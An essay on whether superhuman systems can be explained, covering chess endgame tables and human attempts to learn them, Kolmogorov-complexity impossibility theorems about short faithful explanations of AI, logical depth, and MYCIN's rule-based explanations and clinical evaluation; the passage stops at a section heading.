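Most players used to think that a queen beats a rook easily. Thompson challenged Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, to prove it against Belle, Thompson's chess computer, which used the table to defend. Browne had the queen in one of the hardest positions, 31 moves from a win. He had two hours and 50 moves, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

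Browne stopped after 45 moves. In the computer science thesis *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, Jansen (1992) later checked the game against the table and found that 12 of Browne's moves were mistakes. None of them threw away the win, but together they delayed it by 23 moves. Browne was therefore still nine moves from winning, with only five moves left.

After a week of intensive preparation, he tried again from almost the same position, turned round on the board. This time he made 12 mistakes, which together added 19 moves, and won on the 50th move.

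The sources disagree about the year of Browne's match against Belle. Jansen gives 1977, citing a book on computer chess and Thompson himself. *Browne v Belle*, a Chess.com post by DavidMMIX, gives 1978, and Friedel remembers the early 1980s. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a January 1979 article about queen against rook, filed under Browne, Belle and a 1978 computer chess championship, so Friedel's date is too late. Both of Jansen's sources date from more than a decade after the match, so 1978 is the most likely year.

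It is not clear how much Browne learned in that week. Jansen points out that the two games went much the same way until about move 31, and suspects Browne was slightly lucky to reach a repeating pattern that happened to be optimal. DavidMMIX describes this pattern as a zugzwang that recurs through the last 16 moves, and recommends that players remember it. So Browne may have found a part of the winning method that people can use, whether by study or luck.

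Like Browne, other strong players found this ending hard. Jansen examined 24 games between masters and grandmasters that reached it. The players with the queen made a mistake on about a third of their moves, and lost an average of 0.72 of a move for each move they made. At that rate, a master facing perfect defence would need roughly four times as many moves as necessary, and could expect to win within 50 moves only if the position was no more than about 14 moves from the end.

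Nobody noticed how hard the ending was until players faced a perfect defender, because human defenders played it badly too. They lost 0.83 of a move for each move they made, so the two sides' mistakes roughly cancelled out. All 24 players with the queen won, on average slightly faster than if both sides had played perfectly.

Jansen found that people struggle most in the middle of the win. Within about seven moves of the end, masters can calculate what to do. Far from the end, many moves are equally good, and general advice such as bringing the king away from the edge of the board works well. In between, calculation takes too long, the usual advice is less reliable, and the textbooks had no examples. From roughly 7 to 15 moves from the end, the masters in Jansen's sample would on average have made no progress against perfect defence.

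Friedel once got the world champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov to work together at a computer and try to win with the queen. They also failed, though the attempt was hurried and came after a tournament round. Peter Leko, who was 14 when he stayed at Friedel's house in 1992, failed in the evening but announced at breakfast that he had worked out the strategy in his head while lying in bed. He then beat the computer with what Friedel calls flawless play. This is only an anecdote, and Friedel does not say whether Leko won in the fewest possible moves, but it suggests that this ending has a method that a gifted person can learn.

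The table's play is perfect only in the sense that it picks the defence that lasts longest against a perfect opponent, which may not be the hardest one for a person to beat. Jansen wrote a program that used the table but sometimes chose a theoretically worse move when it predicted that a human opponent would find the resulting position harder. People made larger mistakes on average against this program than against one that used the table in the ordinary way.

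The difference is even clearer in drawn positions. Friedel reports that Thompson's program would sometimes give up its queen for the rook in a drawn position. The table marked the positions before and after the exchange as draws, so the program had no basis for keeping the queen to give its opponent more chances to go wrong.

### Roycroft and the two bishops

People knew which side should win with queen against rook, though they underestimated how hard it was. With two bishops against a knight, most authorities were wrong about the result. In the 19th century, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position, with the knight near a corner, that players came to regard as a fortress, a position the attacker cannot break. The English endgame expert John Roycroft showed in a 1972 book that White could force Black out of that corner, but it seemed to him that Black could set up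 the same defence in another corner.

In 1983 EG, the endgame magazine Roycroft edited, announced that Thompson had settled the question by computer. The two bishops win, apart from some exceptional short draws, but winning can take as many as 66 moves without a capture. The magazine noted that the 50-move rule would need changing, since a player could play perfectly and still run out of moves.

Michie saw a chance to test how much of a perfect player's skill an expert could acquire. Roycroft agreed to be the expert and described the experiment in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988). The ending has about 250 million positions, more than a hundred times as many as queen against rook. Roycroft first prepared without the table, and the researchers then tested his play.

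Roycroft tried to describe the win in phases, each with its own aim, but he could not put one phase into words. Players could see the moves in that phase and check that they brought the win closer, but he could not tell them what the moves were for.

In the second part of the experiment, Roycroft had access to the table. Michie and Hayes-Michie summarise the work by saying he was "unable to master the entire domain" but achieved at least partial mastery. He was one person studying one ending, so his result doesn't show that nobody could do better. But Michie considered him the world's foremost endgame scholar, and few people would have worked as hard at it.

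Michie's group then studied an ending they expected to be even harder, two bishops against a queen, with about a hundred million positions. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest wins and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three responded, and all three asked the researchers not to publish their comments. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the grandmasters were awed by the complexity of the problem. That may be true of some, but others may have had different reasons for not responding, such as not wanting to do unpaid work.

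A few years later, a grandmaster did put computer analysis of the two bishops to practical use. At the Linares tournament in 1992, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned their game (stopped it to finish later) in a position that could lead to two bishops against a knight. *A Database as a Second* reports that Timman prepared from published computer analysis of the ending and won. He only needed to know more than Speelman, not to match the table. According to the article, endgame tables had otherwise had little effect on how grandmasters played.

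### A proof is not always a reason

If somebody asks why the table recommends a certain bishop move, a completely faithful answer is that the move leads to a position labelled 80 and no other legal move leads to a lower label. If they then ask why that position is labelled 80, the answer is that every reply by Black leads to a position with a lower label, and so on down to the end of the win.

This answer is correct, but people cannot use it. If Black has five possible replies on each of the next 20 turns, a full justification has to cover about 95 trillion lines of play. Many of these lines pass through the same positions, so a table of manageable size can hold the result. But knowing that the table gives 80 for this position does not help a player choose a good move in the next one without the table.

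The rook move in the small example above has a label that proves it correct, but it also has a reason that fits in one sentence, which is that Black must now step into the corner. A player who understands this reason will look for similar waiting moves in other positions. The labels for the moves in Roycroft's wordless phase are just as reliable, but nobody had found a reason of this kind for those moves.

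The queen-against-rook table defends better than any person, as the results against Browne and the others show, and anyone who has followed the four positions in the first table knows how the endgame table works. This counts against the claim that a superhuman system cannot be explained, if explaining a system means describing its whole mechanism. A defender of the claim can reply that explaining how the table was made is different from explaining its chess. That is true, but a defender who says this accepts that a system can be superhuman and, in one sense, fully explained.

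The reply also does not show that the table contains ideas too deep for people. The program that builds it uses only the definitions of a legal move and checkmate, and the rest is bookkeeping. When people cannot find a reason for a move, they cannot tell from the outside whether they have missed a pattern, as Leko had before he went to bed, or whether there is no pattern and the move works only because of how a very large number of particular variations turn out.

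Perfect play seems to get harder to follow as the number of pieces increases, and perhaps as the wins get longer. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a 2000 paper by Thompson on rook and knight against two knights, an endgame whose longest win takes 262 moves. The method in the example also produced this result, using a larger list. A short program can therefore produce output that people find incomprehensible, which will matter for the theorems about short explanations in the next section.

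### Michie's human window

Michie thought this gap between correct answers and usable reasons was a practical danger. A program can play an ending in two extreme ways. It can store the answer to every position and calculate nothing, as an endgame table does, or it can store very little and calculate an enormous amount, as Deep Blue did. People can only remember a modest number of patterns and calculate a few moves ahead. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that a person could understand and carry out in their head. A program outside this window may give better answers, but its users cannot check its reasoning or take over when it fails.

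Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted rules that both computers and human brains could interpret. Without such rules, they thought it dangerous to automate tasks such as air traffic control and nuclear accident warnings. Chess endings were an easy and safe place to practise, because the table gives the right answer for every position and a bad explanation hurts nobody.

Asking experts for their rules had not worked well. According to Michie and Hayes-Michie, experts are confident that they can state the rules they use, but the more complex the skill, the more of it is intuitive and inaccessible to everyone, including the expert. Human apprentices avoid this problem by learning from examples, so the researchers used programs that do the same. These programs start with a set of classified cases and produce a decision tree that classifies new ones. The researchers found that the resulting rules often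 helped users understand the subject better, and hoped to extend the method to problems so complex that no human expertise existed.

In the same year Michie turned this hope into a standard for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if it uses data to improve its performance. The strong criterion also requires it to state what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong criterion further requires that people can use what it states, so that they perform better after studying it than after studying the data alone.

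An endgame table fails this standard even though it plays perfectly, while a much weaker program would pass if it taught Roycroft the missing phase. The ultra-strong criterion has the advantage of being testable. A researcher can give an explanation to some players and count how many more positions they win, rather than asking whether the explanation seems clear.

### Ten goals for the bishop and knight

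In *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2009), Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko tried to extract teachable knowledge from an endgame table. They chose the ending of king, bishop and knight against a lone king. The stronger side can win from all but a few trivial positions, in at most 33 moves. But it can force checkmate only in a corner of the colour its bishop moves on, and many good players find it difficult to drive the other king there.

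Rules learned from the table alone might have been accurate but meaningless to a chess player, so the researchers had a human expert and a learning program take turns. The program picked a position that its current rules handled badly, and the expert suggested a goal for White and gave a reason. For example, White should confine Black's king because it was near the edge but free to move. The program then looked for a rule that used this reason. It searched a few moves ahead to see how White could achieve the goal, and used the table to check whether doing so brought checkmate closer. If the rule led to bad play in another position, the program showed that position to the expert, who could revise the reason or add a new concept.

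The process ended with ten goals in a fixed order, plus a default for when none of them applies. The player pursues the first goal on the list that can be reached within a few moves. Checkmate is first, and other goals include shrinking the area open to Black's king, pushing it towards the right corner and bringing White's own king closer. This is much nearer to how people play than a list of labels, because a player can remember ten goals and calculate a few moves at a time.

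In return, the researchers gave up the shortest win. A move is acceptable if it achieves the current goal and makes progress, even when the table has a faster one, so a player who follows the list will often need more moves. Chess teachers who reviewed the strategy considered it suitable for teaching, and grandmasters who looked at games played with it found the play instructive and similar to that of a human. These opinions do not establish that the strategy meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires that students who learn the ten goals go on to win more often.

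The ten goals are a second, slower way to win, which the researchers could check against the table. They do not explain why the table lists a particular move as best, since the table has no goals. The choice of ending also made the task easier, because textbooks had taught a method for bishop and knight long before anyone built a table, so the expert began with most of the necessary concepts. For the phase that defeated Roycroft, an expert would have had to supply concepts that no chess player was known to have.

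## Impossibility theorems about short and faithful explanations

Endgame tables show that a short description does not guarantee understanding. Three papers argue that people cannot have even a short description of a capable AI, because any explanation brief enough to read must be wrong somewhere. Their arguments rest on the fact that some things have no short description. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a thing's shortest description.

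### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of "01" repeated a million times. This takes two million characters to write out, but a program of about 60 characters prints it. If you instead toss a coin two million times and write 0 for heads and 1 for tails, almost certainly no program much shorter than the resulting string can print it. You can do little better than a program that contains the whole string.

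There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 zeros and ones, but only 1,023 programs shorter than 10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a program can save c bits on fewer than one string in 2^c.

Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program can include a translator. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is low, but calculating it exactly also requires showing that no shorter program exists, and no general method can do that.

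Functions have a Kolmogorov complexity too. For a chess program, which takes a position and returns a move, this complexity is the length of the shortest program that returns the same move in every position. It can be much less than the size of the file on disk, as it is for an endgame table.

### Yampolskiy on decisions that cannot be compressed

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that certain decisions made by superintelligent systems in new and unrestricted domains are unexplainable in his sense. He also claims that certain decisions by these systems are incomprehensible, which means that no person could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of them. He exempts simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

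Yampolskiy's argument for unexplainability treats explaining as lossless compression, which shortens a file but lets one recover the original exactly. A decision depends on the input and the whole model. An explanation has to be simpler than a printout of the model to be useful, and it has to keep everything relevant to the decision to be accurate. One can write any combination of input and model as a whole number, and by the counting argument some whole numbers have no shorter description. He concludes that some decisions have no accurate explanation that is simple enough to help.

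He illustrates this with a mortgage lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An applicant would learn nothing from a list of all hundred and the network's weights. An explanation that named only the one or two most important facts would be understandable but inaccurate, since the others also contributed and could have changed the decision.

Some decisions have a short and completely accurate explanation and others don't, depending on the network. If the network refuses everybody who has no income and large debts, whatever the other 98 facts are, then "you have no income and large debts" fully explains that refusal. The counting argument proves that some numbers are incompressible, but not that any AI's decision is among them, and a trained network is not a random pick from all the files of its size.

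Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that it would have to pass over better ones. Where this happens, the AI does perform worse, but the difference may be small. A player who follows the ten goals for bishop and knight also passes over better moves, and the only loss is a slower checkmate.

The case for incomprehensibility rests partly on human limits. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion, and some correct explanations may be too long for anyone to take in. That is plausible, but people also write things down and divide long arguments among many readers.

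Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements about the natural numbers have no proof within a given formal system. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. The analogy fails because an unprovable statement has no proof of any length in that system, whereas every decision a machine has made came from a finite computation, and a record of that computation accounts for it completely. That record may be far too long to read, so the obstacle is again the length of the explanation.

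### The Complexity Gap Theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an AI system as a function f that assigns an output to every input, and an explanation as another function g that people can interpret and that assigns roughly the same outputs. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem proves that if the Kolmogorov complexity of g is lower than that of f by more than a small constant, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input.

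If g agreed with f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f. But f has no program that short, so g and f must differ on at least one input.

The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program equivalent to the AI, which may be much shorter than the AI itself. If a network with a billion weights behaved exactly like a thousand-line program, the theorem would allow a perfect explanation a thousand lines long.

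A difference on one input may also be unimportant. Suppose a calculator multiplies correctly except for one random pair of 100-digit numbers, for which it gives a random 200-digit answer. An exact description must include the pair and the wrong answer, which takes about 1,300 bits. "It multiplies" is shorter, so by the theorem it must be wrong somewhere, but it is wrong for only one pair out of roughly 10^200, and hardly anyone would call it a bad explanation.

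The exception could be the only input that matters. If the machine were a lock, the one input that the explanation gets wrong might be a password that lets a burglar in. The theorem does not identify this input, so it gives no reason to expect either a harmless error or a dangerous one. "KataGo defends its groups when they are in danger" is a good short explanation of nearly all of KataGo's games, but it fails for the large rings of stones that let amateurs win.

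Rao also tries to say how large the error must be. If an explanation is too simple, its worst error is at least the smallest difference between two possible outputs. For a system that answers yes or no, this means at least one wrong answer, as before. For a system whose output can be any number, two outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the lower bound is zero, which holds for any explanation.

The result on random functions is more convincing. In a random function, a coin toss decides the answer to each possible yes-or-no question. Rao states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of them. This is too strong, because an explanation could list 90% of the answers, guess the rest, and be wrong on only about 5%. But the method of proof, which compares the number of short programs with the number of possible functions, does work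 for explanations up to about a sixth as long as the list. So random functions have no good short explanation. But no system could learn one from examples, since the answers it had seen would be no guide to the others, so a network that does well on new inputs must have learned some regularity.

For smooth functions, whose output changes only a little when the input changes a little, Rao describes an approximate explanation that divides the range of each input into sections and lists one output for every combination of sections. With ten sections per input, a function of three inputs needs 1,000 entries, and a function of 100 inputs needs 10^100. Rao concludes that the complexity of explanations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But this calculation covers only one method, and some functions of 100 inputs have much shorter explanations, such as a weighted sum, which needs only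 100 weights.

Other results in the same paper are more encouraging. An explanation of how a system behaves near one particular input can be much shorter than an explanation of how it behaves everywhere. The length also depends more on how the real inputs vary than on how many there are, so if a system receives 1,000 measurements that vary in only about ten independent ways, the length depends on the ten.

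### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

Suzuki and Wang consider systems such as language models, which assign probabilities to many possible answers. They argue that four things cannot all be true, which they call a quadrilemma: the right answers are complex, the AI performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret the explanation. Since nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of "interpretable", they require only that the explanation be short, which they regard as necessary for people to interpret it.

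They measure performance by log perplexity, which is low when the AI considers the true answer likely. An AI that gives the true answer a probability of 1/2 has a log perplexity of 1 bit. At a probability of 1/1,024 it is 10 bits, and if the AI is certain of the true answer it is 0. An explanation of how the AI responds to a question is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer, as precisely as one likes. The conditional complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it when given the question. With everything in bits, the theorem is:

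log perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ conditional complexity of the true answer − small terms

One small term is a constant that is the same for all systems, questions and answers, and the other grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length. The inequality holds for every question and answer, so it also holds on average.

The proof constructs a program that produces the true answer. The program contains the explanation and uses it to calculate the probability of each possible answer. It then assigns each answer a code word, with shorter code words for more probable answers. An answer with a probability of 1/1,024, for example, gets a code word of about 10 bits. The program also contains the true answer's code word, which it decodes to produce that answer. Apart from some fixed machinery, the program needs only the explanation and this code word. The inequality follows because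 the shortest program that produces the true answer cannot be longer than this one.

If the answers are complex and the AI is confident and right, the log perplexity is close to zero and the explanation has to be long. If the answers are the results of future coin tosses, the AI cannot predict them, so its log perplexity is high enough to satisfy the inequality however short the explanation is.

### How long does the explanation have to be?

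The theorem requires a long explanation only when the answer's conditional complexity is large. That complexity can exceed the answer's length by at most a constant, because a program can always produce the answer with the instruction "print" followed by the answer's full text.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the ceiling is one bit plus the constant. For a chess move, it is 14 bits plus the constant: six bits for each of the two squares and two for the piece that a pawn may become. The small terms in the theorem can easily be larger than these ceilings, and then the theorem requires nothing. A page of 3,000 characters, at seven bits each, has a ceiling of about 21,000 bits. A person can read such a page in less than three minutes at 238 words a minute, the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang use.

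They use that speed to show that nobody can read a neural network. A network with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 16 billion bits, and someone reading nonstop would get through only about 4 billion bits a year. That is a good reason not to count a printout of the weights as an explanation. But the theorem does not require an explanation anywhere near that long for a page of text, and the paper does not mention the ceiling.

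If a system always gives the same answer to the same question, the answer can serve as the explanation. By the paper's definition, "the output is Paris" is a completely faithful explanation of how a system responds when asked for the capital of France, because a program can calculate every probability from it. The answer also serves as the explanation in Suzuki and Wang's example of a high bound, where the right answer is always one long string without any pattern. The explanation has to be long because it must contain that string.

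A supporter could extend the same proof by treating a million questions as one very long question, so that a single explanation of the whole system would have to account for all million answers. If those answers are people's phone numbers, which follow no rule, the explanation must be about as long as a phone book. This version probably does apply to language models, which store a huge number of unrelated facts. But a phone book is easy to understand despite its length, and its users read only the line they need.

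Suzuki and Wang also point out that one can count a network's internal values as part of its output. This raises the ceiling enormously, because the output then includes every activation. But an explanation that covered every activation would contain much more than most people want, and would be close to the account of every weight that Bryson considers useless.

The authors acknowledge that the conditional complexity is practically impossible to calculate, and that it would be small if somebody wrote a short program that gave the right answers. They doubt that this will happen for text, because computers could not write well before large language models, but they present this as a hypothesis.

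### Short descriptions of superhuman players

For chess, such a program is easy to write. It tries every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then works back to find the best move. It would play perfectly if it had time to finish. The best move in a position therefore has low conditional complexity, however hard it is to find. The best moves in a million positions together have hardly more, since the same program finds them all.

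Similarly, even a very long proof can have a low conditional complexity, because a fairly short program can print it when given the theorem. The program goes through all possible texts in order of length, tests each one with a proof checker and prints the first valid proof. It will eventually find one if the theorem has a proof.

Real superhuman players are not perfect, so the search program does not describe exactly what they do. But a system that learns by playing against itself has another kind of short description. Finzi and colleagues observe that AlphaZero learned only from the rules of the game and a training procedure, both simple to describe, and that the resulting networks are large and superhuman. The rules, the training code and the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices) determine every weight, provided the hardware carries out the steps the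 same way each time. By the classical measure, then, the network holds little more information than the training program. Finzi and colleagues think it is "clearly missing the mark" to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, and they fault the measure for ignoring how much computation is needed.

This reply is weaker for language models, whose weights also depend on the text they learned from. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) estimates that the 2020 language model GPT-3 learned from about 245 billion words, which would take a thousand people nearly four years to read at eight hours a day. The Kolmogorov complexity of such a model could be very high.

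Ability and complexity therefore do not have to go together. A perfect chess player is simple but unbeatable, while a random function is useless despite being as complex as possible. This undermines another of Rao's results, a "regulatory impossibility" theorem that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. In the proof, Rao takes "unrestricted capabilities" to mean that a system's complexity can grow without limit, which is the point in dispute. The proof also requires the error to grow with the complexity, but Rao's lower bound on the error is the smallest difference between two outputs, which stays the same regardless of complexity.

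### Logical depth

AlphaZero's training code and seed are a short and completely faithful description of its network, but they are no help to a person, who would have to carry out the whole training run to get anything from them. The obstacle is the time this would take. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, introduced a measure of such time called logical depth. In the simple version used in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), an object's logical depth is the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description.

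Bennett's full definition also allows programs slightly longer than the shortest one. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains that this is because a tiny change can determine which of two programs of nearly the same length is the shortest, and one may take far more time to run than the other.

Length and depth can differ greatly:

| Object | Shortest description | Time to produce the object from it |
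|---|---|---|
| "01" repeated a million times | Very short | Very short |
| Two million coin tosses | About as long as the list | Very short, since the program only prints the list |
| Phone book | Long | Short |
| Queen-against-rook table | Short | Half a day on Thompson's mainframe |
| Perfect play for all of chess | Short | Far longer than any computer could run |

The last two times are for the methods people know, and nobody has proved that an equally short program could not be much faster.

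*Organized Complexity* (2016) argues for looking beyond Kolmogorov complexity, because a list of coin tosses contains a great deal of information in Kolmogorov's sense but is worthless, since any other list would do as well. Bennett located the value of a message in its "buried redundancy" (quoted in *Algorithmic statistics*, 2016), meaning the parts that the receiver could have worked out without being told, but only with a great deal of money, time or computation. A superhuman chess move fits this description well, because the loser knew the rules and could in principle have worked the move out, but not in the time available.

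Under Bennett's "slow growth law", a quick calculation is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. So if an explanation lets a reader reach a deep result quickly, the explanation must itself be deep, and somebody or something has already done the long calculation. *Complexity in the Universe* applies the same idea to nature and describes complex states as ones that would be implausible without a long history.

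This makes good explanations of superhuman play difficult, though not impossible, to find, even when they are easy to use. The ten goals for bishop and knight took a lot of work to produce, but a player can now just remember them.

Neither Rao's theorem nor Suzuki and Wang's takes computation time into account. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation, noting that modern networks reuse their weights and so do more computation than their size suggests. Finzi and colleagues have begun to build a theory that does include time. Their "epiplexity" is meant to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer.

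### Wolfram and computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, makes an argument about the time a prediction takes rather than the length of an explanation. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no one can find its result with much less work than carrying out all its steps. He holds that many very simple programs are irreducible, and that an AI that makes full use of computation will be too. If he is right, someone who knows every rule such an AI follows still has to run it to see what it will do, and no simpler account can substitute for running it.

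A standard example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and changes at every step according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The rule takes a minute to learn, but there is no general shortcut for working out what a large pattern will turn into.

Even so, people can predict a good deal about it. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer who cannot simulate the whole grid can still learn what kinds of objects appear and how they behave. One such object, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps, so a person can predict that after four million steps it will be a million squares away, provided it meets nothing on the way. Similarly, an observer who cannot forecast a chaotic system's exact state far ahead can learn how often it is in each kind of state. Sarkar gives the example of engineers, who predict how fluids flow using equations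 that ignore the individual particles.

Wolfram accepts this, and writes of "pockets" of reducibility within irreducible processes. Pelrine's rule about rings describes such a pocket in KataGo's play. Irreducibility therefore rules out shortcuts for some questions about a system, but not necessarily for others. The important questions may be among those without shortcuts. A prediction about a glider fails as soon as something hits it, and a prediction that an AI will behave well could likewise fail when the AI meets a situation unlike any that people have studied.

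### Explaining only what matters

None of the three papers concludes that people should give up on explanation. Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to stop aiming for complete faithfulness and to explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They say regulators should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Where a simpler, weaker model is good enough, people can use it instead and may be able to explain it fully. Rao wants regulators to state how much error they will accept in an explanation, with stricter limits for riskier uses, and not to demand "full explainability" without defining it.

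Yampolskiy is more worried about what happens without accurate explanations. Engineers need them to find the causes of failures, and people who get used to accepting an AI's answers on trust would not notice if it began to give wrong or manipulative ones.

Suzuki and Wang's theorem supports their advice less than they think, but the advice is sensible because people already explain themselves in this way. In one of Sarkar's examples, an employee explains being late by saying that the bus did not run. This explanation is enough for the employer, although it leaves out almost everything that went on in the employee's brain that morning.

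It is hard to know in advance what matters. Before 2022, anyone explaining KataGo to Go players would have left out its handling of large rings, because nobody knew it was important. Researchers can reduce the risk of missing something important by picking a property that clearly matters and proving that it holds for every input, without explaining the rest of the system. They have done this for some small networks.

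## MYCIN and NooK: strong programs built from readable rules

Unlike the theorems about short explanations, Cheng's argument applies to any number of rules. Cheng argues that the knowledge that makes large language models (LLMs) useful cannot be written as rules. Cheng's proof is that a full explanation of an LLM would amount to an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than LLMs, so no full explanation exists. Cheng considers this result stronger than Rao's theorem, which gives only a trade-off, because it implies that the abilities that cannot be explained are the valuable ones.

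The same reasoning would prove that nobody can explain Deep Blue, even though IBM's engineers wrote the complete rules for choosing its moves. Those rules would count as an expert system, and the expert systems of the 1980s could not have beaten Kasparov. By this reasoning, the engineers' rules could not fully describe Deep Blue, which is absurd because Deep Blue consists of those rules. The proof uses "expert system" in two senses, first for any possible set of readable rules and then for only the sets that engineers managed to write.

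Even a sound proof would not establish the conclusion about value, because it would show only that the rules miss some of an LLM's abilities. Those abilities might be minor, and the rules might capture a great deal that people want.

The proof also uses "fully explained" to mean that the rules cover every input. By that standard, nobody has explained the human body, though doctors can often say why a patient has a fever. Cheng also values such partial explanations, and considers research that identifies individual mechanisms inside networks valuable for science and safety.

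### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Cheng finds support in the idea of tacit knowledge, which Michael Polanyi summed up in 1966 as "we know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to say how. The usual explanation is that there is too much detail to tell. Harry Collins, who has classified the kinds of tacit knowledge, holds that physics could describe cycling completely, but people cannot calculate fast enough to use the description while they ride.

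Cheng thinks the obstacle is one of principle, because no number of if-then rules can capture quantities that all vary continuously with one another. For example, the butcher Cook Ding's best wrist angle depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the knife has gone. That depth depends on the force applied so far, which depended on the earlier wrist angle.

But equations often describe this kind of mutual dependence. The path of each planet depends on where all the others are, and Newton's law of gravity describes that dependence in one line. Working out the consequences takes a lot of calculation, which is Collins's point. Yampolskiy's huge tree of "if" statements would also be a complete discrete description of an LLM. Engineers did spend decades trying to write down what experts know, as Cheng says, but they may have failed because the job was far too laborious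 rather than impossible.

Cheng also doubts that a larger AI could explain a smaller one, because somebody would then have to explain the larger one. But people can test an explanation by using it to predict what the smaller system will do, without knowing how the larger system came up with it.

### How MYCIN answered "why"

Some expert systems worked very well. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to prescribe. Under one of its rules, if a bacterium is round and "gram-negative" (a result of a standard dye test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8. This number measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. If a condition is only 0.8 certain, MYCIN multiplies the two numbers and gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.64.

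MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked up every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition had not yet been established, MYCIN made establishing it a new goal and looked up the rules for that. When no rule could supply the answer, as with the result of the dye test, it prompted the doctor for it. If all the conditions of a rule held, the rule "fired" and MYCIN recorded its conclusion.

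Doctors could ask MYCIN to explain its questions and conclusions. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, it is therefore likely to belong to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up to the next goal and replies that it needs the category to identify the organism. The doctor can also ask HOW it established something. For the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN names the rule it applied. For the dye test result, it replies "You said so" because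 the doctor had entered it.

To give these answers, MYCIN used a record of the goals it had set and the rules it had tried, and translated the rules into English. Its explanations were faithful because they consisted of the rules it had used.

MYCIN's explanations often lacked the reason behind a rule. William Clancey discovered this when he tried to teach medical students with the program's rules. His paper *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, but MYCIN contained only the rule. MYCIN also tried rules in the order people had entered them, so often the only reason it asked one question before another was that the first question's rule had a lower number.

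When the researchers asked the doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't either. They could state the rule, which was all MYCIN needed, but not the reason for it. Clancey later recalled that he had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and that it took him more than ten years to see that a list of rules is only a representation of what the doctors knew.

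### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, a study by Yu, Fagan and colleagues first published in 1979, tested the program on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. The task was to choose drugs before anyone had identified the cause. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The doctors and the student could use any textbook and take as long as they liked.

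Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received. They did not know who had written which prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. These are some of the results:

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
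|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating of all ten prescribers, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The test shows that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as specialists, but it had too few cases to establish that MYCIN was superhuman. Cheng argues that expert systems could encode only the shallowest layer of an expert's knowledge, but that layer was enough for MYCIN to match the specialists on this task.

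If MYCIN had prescribed better than all eight judges, this test might not have revealed it, because the judges could have marked down prescriptions better than their own. Manheim describes the same weakness in chess when grandmasters grade moves. In one case MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin, but the other four judges would have added a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. The lowest-rated specialist never missed a treatable cause.

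### Why doctors never used it

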